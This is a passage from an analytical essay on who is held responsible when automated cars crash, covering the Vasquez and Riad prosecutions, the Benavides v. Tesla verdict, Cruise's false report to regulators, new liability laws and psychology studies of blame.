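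Talk of autonomy might have helped Vasquez. People who believe that a car drives itself have less reason to blame the person behind the wheel, and the charge made sense only if she was responsible for the car whatever Uber called it. Courts were holding pilots responsible for automated aircraft long before anyone prosecuted a safety driver, and that practice explains the charge at least as well as talk of autonomy does. Ganesh relies on this history too. When she writes that ethics "defer to conventional accident accountability approaches", she is describing an older rule that still applied after people began calling cars autonomous.

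When discussing how cars come to be designed, Ganesh says in *What Is an Autonomous Vehicle?* that she is not suggesting "a causal or circular link between imagination, discourse, and design", although she thinks visions of the future can fulfil themselves. Claiming that public talk leads to a criminal charge requires at least as much caution.

A more modest claim is easier to defend, namely that the operator was already responsible and calling the car autonomous made that easier to forget. This is plausible for Tesla's customers, who bought a feature named Autopilot, but less so for Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road. On this view, the language affects how people behave before a crash more than who is liable afterwards.

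### Insurance, machine vision and the policy knot

Ganesh's remedies do not depend on the causal claim. She calls for new social protections and insurance for test drivers and future owners who have limited ability to intervene. Insurance could help with legal costs and compensation, but it would not have protected Vasquez from a conviction. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, so Vasquez needed protection from carrying the criminal blame alone.

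Ganesh also wants car companies to take responsibility for how the computer vision industry develops, tests and releases its products, partly because errors may affect some groups more than others. She cites Benjamin Wilson and colleagues, who found in 2019 that detection systems performed worse on pedestrians with darker skin. She asks how people who live where companies test their cars can be sure that the software will recognise them. Such a duty would have covered only part of what went wrong in Tempe, because a company could meet a strict standard for recognising pedestrians and still program its car to wait a second before braking.

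Ganesh takes her broadest proposal from Meg Leta Jones, who wants lawmakers to replace the loop with a "policy knot" that connects the law with how people design and use a system. Ganesh adopts the idea because a driverless car depends on people in many places, but the loop includes only one supervisor.

Ganesh's knot gives policy a direction but is not yet a rule. The Tempe crash suggests what a rule might contain. Arizona could have allowed testing only with a second person in the car, regular checks of the driver video and working emergency brakes. Uber would then have had to answer for staffing and design before its cars went onto public roads.

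## Who has been held responsible in later crashes, and whom do people blame?

Ganesh writes that when an automated car fails, the human is "inevitably held accountable". Few cases had finished when she wrote this. Prosecutors, juries and regulators have since dealt with several more, with mixed results, and psychologists have asked thousands of people whom they would blame for hypothetical crashes.

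### A conviction in Los Angeles

The prosecution of Kevin Aziz Riad is the closest later parallel to that of Vasquez. In 2019 his Tesla, running on Autopilot, went through a red light in Los Angeles County and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that he appeared to be the first motorist in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash in a partly automated car. Vasquez had faced a felony charge earlier, but she was testing a car for her employer, while Riad was using one sold to the public.

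Aziz Riad pleaded no contest, which let him accept the conviction without admitting guilt. He faced more than seven years in prison. The judge gave him two years' probation, 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service, according to CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla 'Autopilot' crash which killed two motorists avoids jail*. Fortune (2023) reported that he also had to pay $23,000 in restitution. His probation was a year shorter than Vasquez's, although his offence was more serious than the endangerment Vasquez pleaded guilty to.

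So far this fits Ganesh's pattern, because prosecutors pursued the driver and not Tesla. But federal regulators did act on Tesla's design. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated a series of crashes, including this one, before Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars in December 2023 to fix a defective system for checking that drivers using Autopilot were paying attention. The NTSB had faulted Uber for much the same weakness. The recall did not punish Tesla or give the victims' families anything. One victim's widow blamed both Tesla and the driver, Aziz Riad, and thought his probation was too lenient, according to The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023).

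### Two juries and Tesla

A civil jury can divide fault for a crash between the driver and the manufacturer, so its verdict is a better test than a prosecutor's charging decision of whether companies escape responsibility.

In 2023 a California jury sided with Tesla in a lawsuit over the death of Micah Lee, whose Model 3 veered off a highway at 65 mph and hit a palm tree. The crash also seriously injured his two passengers. The plaintiffs blamed Autopilot and asked for $400 million plus punitive damages. Tesla replied that Lee had drunk alcohol before driving and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on (Carrier Management, 2023). The jury found no manufacturing defect. Because of the doubt about whether Autopilot was on, the case is poor evidence of how jurors treat a crash in which driver and system both fail.

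*Benavides v. Tesla* arose from such a crash. In April 2019 George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. McGee admitted that his phone had distracted him, but testified, "I trusted the technology too much." He had believed the car would warn him and brake if it detected something ahead, according to Axios' *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry* (2025).

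In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. The verdict required Tesla to pay about $243 million: $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it (quoted in Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

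Tesla maintains that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (quoted by Carscoops). It has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Florida. In July 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, urged that court to vacate the verdict, arguing in part that it would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to reverse the verdict or, failing that, to cap punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cap would reduce punitive damages to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending that summer.

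Unless it is overturned on appeal, the verdict contradicts Ganesh's claim that companies are not liable in the end, and is closer to the shared accountability she was looking for in 2017. It is still consistent with her view that the human gets the blame, since the jurors put two thirds of the fault on McGee. One verdict also cannot show how often companies pay. Carscoops noted that Tesla usually wins such cases or settles them before a verdict.

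### When nobody sits in the driver's seat

When a robotaxi has no safety driver, there is no one in Vasquez's position for prosecutors to charge. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

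In a video call with NHTSA the next morning, Cruise employees described the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of it, but technical trouble kept that part from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging. The company gave NHTSA the full video the same day but never corrected the report, even when it filed another one ten days after the crash.

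Fortune (2024) reported that California suspended Cruise's licence to run driverless cars, and that the company replaced its leaders and laid off about a quarter of its staff. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. In November 2024 Cruise admitted a criminal charge of giving the regulator a false record and agreed to pay $500,000. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms of its deferred prosecution agreement within three years.

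Unlike Uber, Cruise faced a criminal charge, but it was for the false report, not for running over or dragging the woman. An honest report might have spared Cruise the prosecution, so the case is weak evidence that companies now bear criminal responsibility for how their cars drive. Losing its licence probably hurt Cruise far more than the fine, and a regulator can impose that penalty without proving a crime.

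Driverless cars still depend on remote assistants, whom operators employ to advise a car when it cannot handle a situation on its own. A transport researcher who spoke to Ganesh once imagined crowd workers doing a similar job. In San Francisco, blame did not pass to these assistants. Prosecutors attributed the dragging to the car's detection system, and the employees who lost their jobs over the criminal case were those responsible for the false reporting.

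A remote assistant could still become a moral crumple zone if a company relied on one to catch failures within seconds, as Uber relied on Vasquez. But the public would find it harder to single out an assistant than someone sitting at the wheel of the car that hit a pedestrian.

### Who counts as the driver

No US federal law settles who is liable when an automated car crashes. Injured people therefore bring product liability claims under state law, the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains. NHTSA's public meeting in March 2026 produced no guidance on dividing fault. Product liability claims can be harder to prove than claims against a careless driver because the injured person usually has to show that the product was defective, which can mean examining its software, rather than that someone drove carelessly.

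Some states have begun changing who counts as the driver. Tennessee treats the automated driving system as the legal driver when deciding whether a car's owner is liable for an injury or a traffic violation, according to an overview on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" directly to the manufacturer or operator. A 2017 German law requires cars with highly automated driving to record whether the system or the person was in control, the point in dispute in the Lee case.

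Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car needs official authorisation before it can count as self-driving, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", and prosecutors cannot charge that person with offences arising from how the car drives while the system is on. The user-in-charge must still insure the car and take over when the system gives proper warning. For journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator has to oversee the car. The government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so courts have yet to apply these rules.

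This immunity would not have protected Vasquez, Aziz Riad or McGee. It applies only in cars authorised to drive themselves without supervision, and Uber's test car and Tesla's Autopilot both needed a person to watch the road. Supervisors remain liable much as ordinary drivers are, although Ganesh worries most about their position.

These laws support the objection that calling the car the driver can make it easier to hold its maker liable. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, an opinion piece, argues that Waymo has never lost a verdict like the one against Tesla because it accepted liability for its driving system in advance.

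Tesla, by contrast, gave Autopilot a name that suggests autonomy but left responsibility with the person at the wheel. Ganesh's criticism applies best to cases like this, where a company can advertise autonomy without accepting a driver's obligations. The advertising is still a risk for the company. McGee's belief that the car would brake for him was part of the evidence against Tesla in Miami, although nobody can say how much weight the jurors gave it.

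### Whom people blame for invented crashes

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked Americans to judge crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In some of the cars a person or a machine did all the driving. In others one drove while the other supervised and could intervene. One study, with 779 people recruited online, included a case in which the car stayed on course when it could have swerved and killed nobody. Participants rated the blame and causal responsibility of the human, and of either the car or the company that made it, from 0 to 100. The average ratings were:

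| Driver | Supervisor | Human | Car or company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 75.7 | 36.3 |
| Human | Machine | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Machine | Human | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Machine | None | 32.6 | 75.6 |

Participants judged a human supervisor almost as harshly as someone driving an ordinary car. They blamed the machine 16 points less when it had a human supervisor than when it drove alone. This resembles Elish's crumple zone in that a person shields the technology from blame. However, the study does not show that people blame someone who had little control, because the supervisors in these stories could have saved the pedestrian by swerving.

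The effect may also be small. Awad and Levine (2020) published the work with further studies. In one, a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read what looked like newspaper reports, and the human's rating was only 2.6 points higher than the machine's, compared with about 17 points in the first two studies. The researchers expected juries to be too lenient on manufacturers when driver and machine both make mistakes, and suggested federal safety rules as a remedy. The Miami jury did blame the driver more, as they would have predicted, but it also made Tesla pay.

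Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, looked more directly at limited control. They gave each of 250 licensed drivers one of five versions of a story. A partly automated car had driven well for a long time, then met a situation it could not handle and asked its driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn did not, and the car crashed. Robyn had been watching the road in one version, and in the others had been choosing a podcast, reading the news, wondering about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

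Participants recognised that distraction made Robyn less able to take control, but they blamed the distracted driver about 10 points more than the attentive one. They did not blame the manufacturer more when Robyn was less able to act. In the researchers' model, the manufacturer's responsibility was about 56 points below the driver's on a 100-point scale. Whether Robyn had chosen the distraction or drifted off made no significant difference to the blame. If the public reasons the same way about real crashes, it might have blamed Vasquez about as much for daydreaming as for watching television.

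Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable. They argue that a driver's responsibility should not exceed their ability to act, especially when supervising the automation reduced that ability. Their principle is too generous to a driver who chose to read the news, since we blame drunk drivers even though drink makes them less able to stop. The principle is much more persuasive for a driver whose mind wandered, or one who was paying attention and still had to react at once.

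The study is therefore some of the best evidence for Ganesh's argument. However, most participants had rarely or never driven a partly automated car, and the researchers did not tell them how hard it is to supervise one. Jurors who hear expert evidence about a system's design may judge differently.

Other experiments have found that people judge machines more harshly than humans. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) ran two studies, with 198 and 317 people, using stories in which either a human or an automated car made the same mistake. Participants in both studies blamed the automated car more overall, though the differences were modest and the second study was inconclusive for simple driving situations. Peng Liu of Tianjin University and his colleagues found a similar bias against automation in cars with a human supervisor. According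 to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer more, and wanted more compensation for the victim, when the automation caused the crash than when a human driver did.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who made the mistake. Franklin's stories had a single driver, and Liu's team compared crashes caused by the automation with crashes caused by a person. In the Awad studies, people blamed the human more than the machine when both had failed, as at Tempe. In three more recent studies, published as *Who's to Blame?* (2025), Meier, Wylie and Laham found that people blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine, and that blaming one reduced the blame for the other. This suggests that blame depends on whose mistake people notice rather than on a general habit of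 protecting machines. A driver looking at a phone is much easier to notice than software that keeps changing an object's label.

People also assign some blame to an occupant who has no part in the driving. In the Awad study, the occupant of a fully automated car received a rating of 32.6. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) similarly warn in *Not in Control, but Liable?* that people who use driverless cars and taxis may face social pressure after a crash.

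People can also blame the victim. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports an experiment in which mock jurors divided fault for harm involving generative AI. When they learned that the AI could not bear fault, they often moved its share to the victim and the user. The experiment did not involve cars, but the result matters for them because the official account of Herzberg's death already counted her crossing among the causes. Laws that name a company as responsible for the driving could reduce this risk by giving jurors someone to hold liable in the machine's place.
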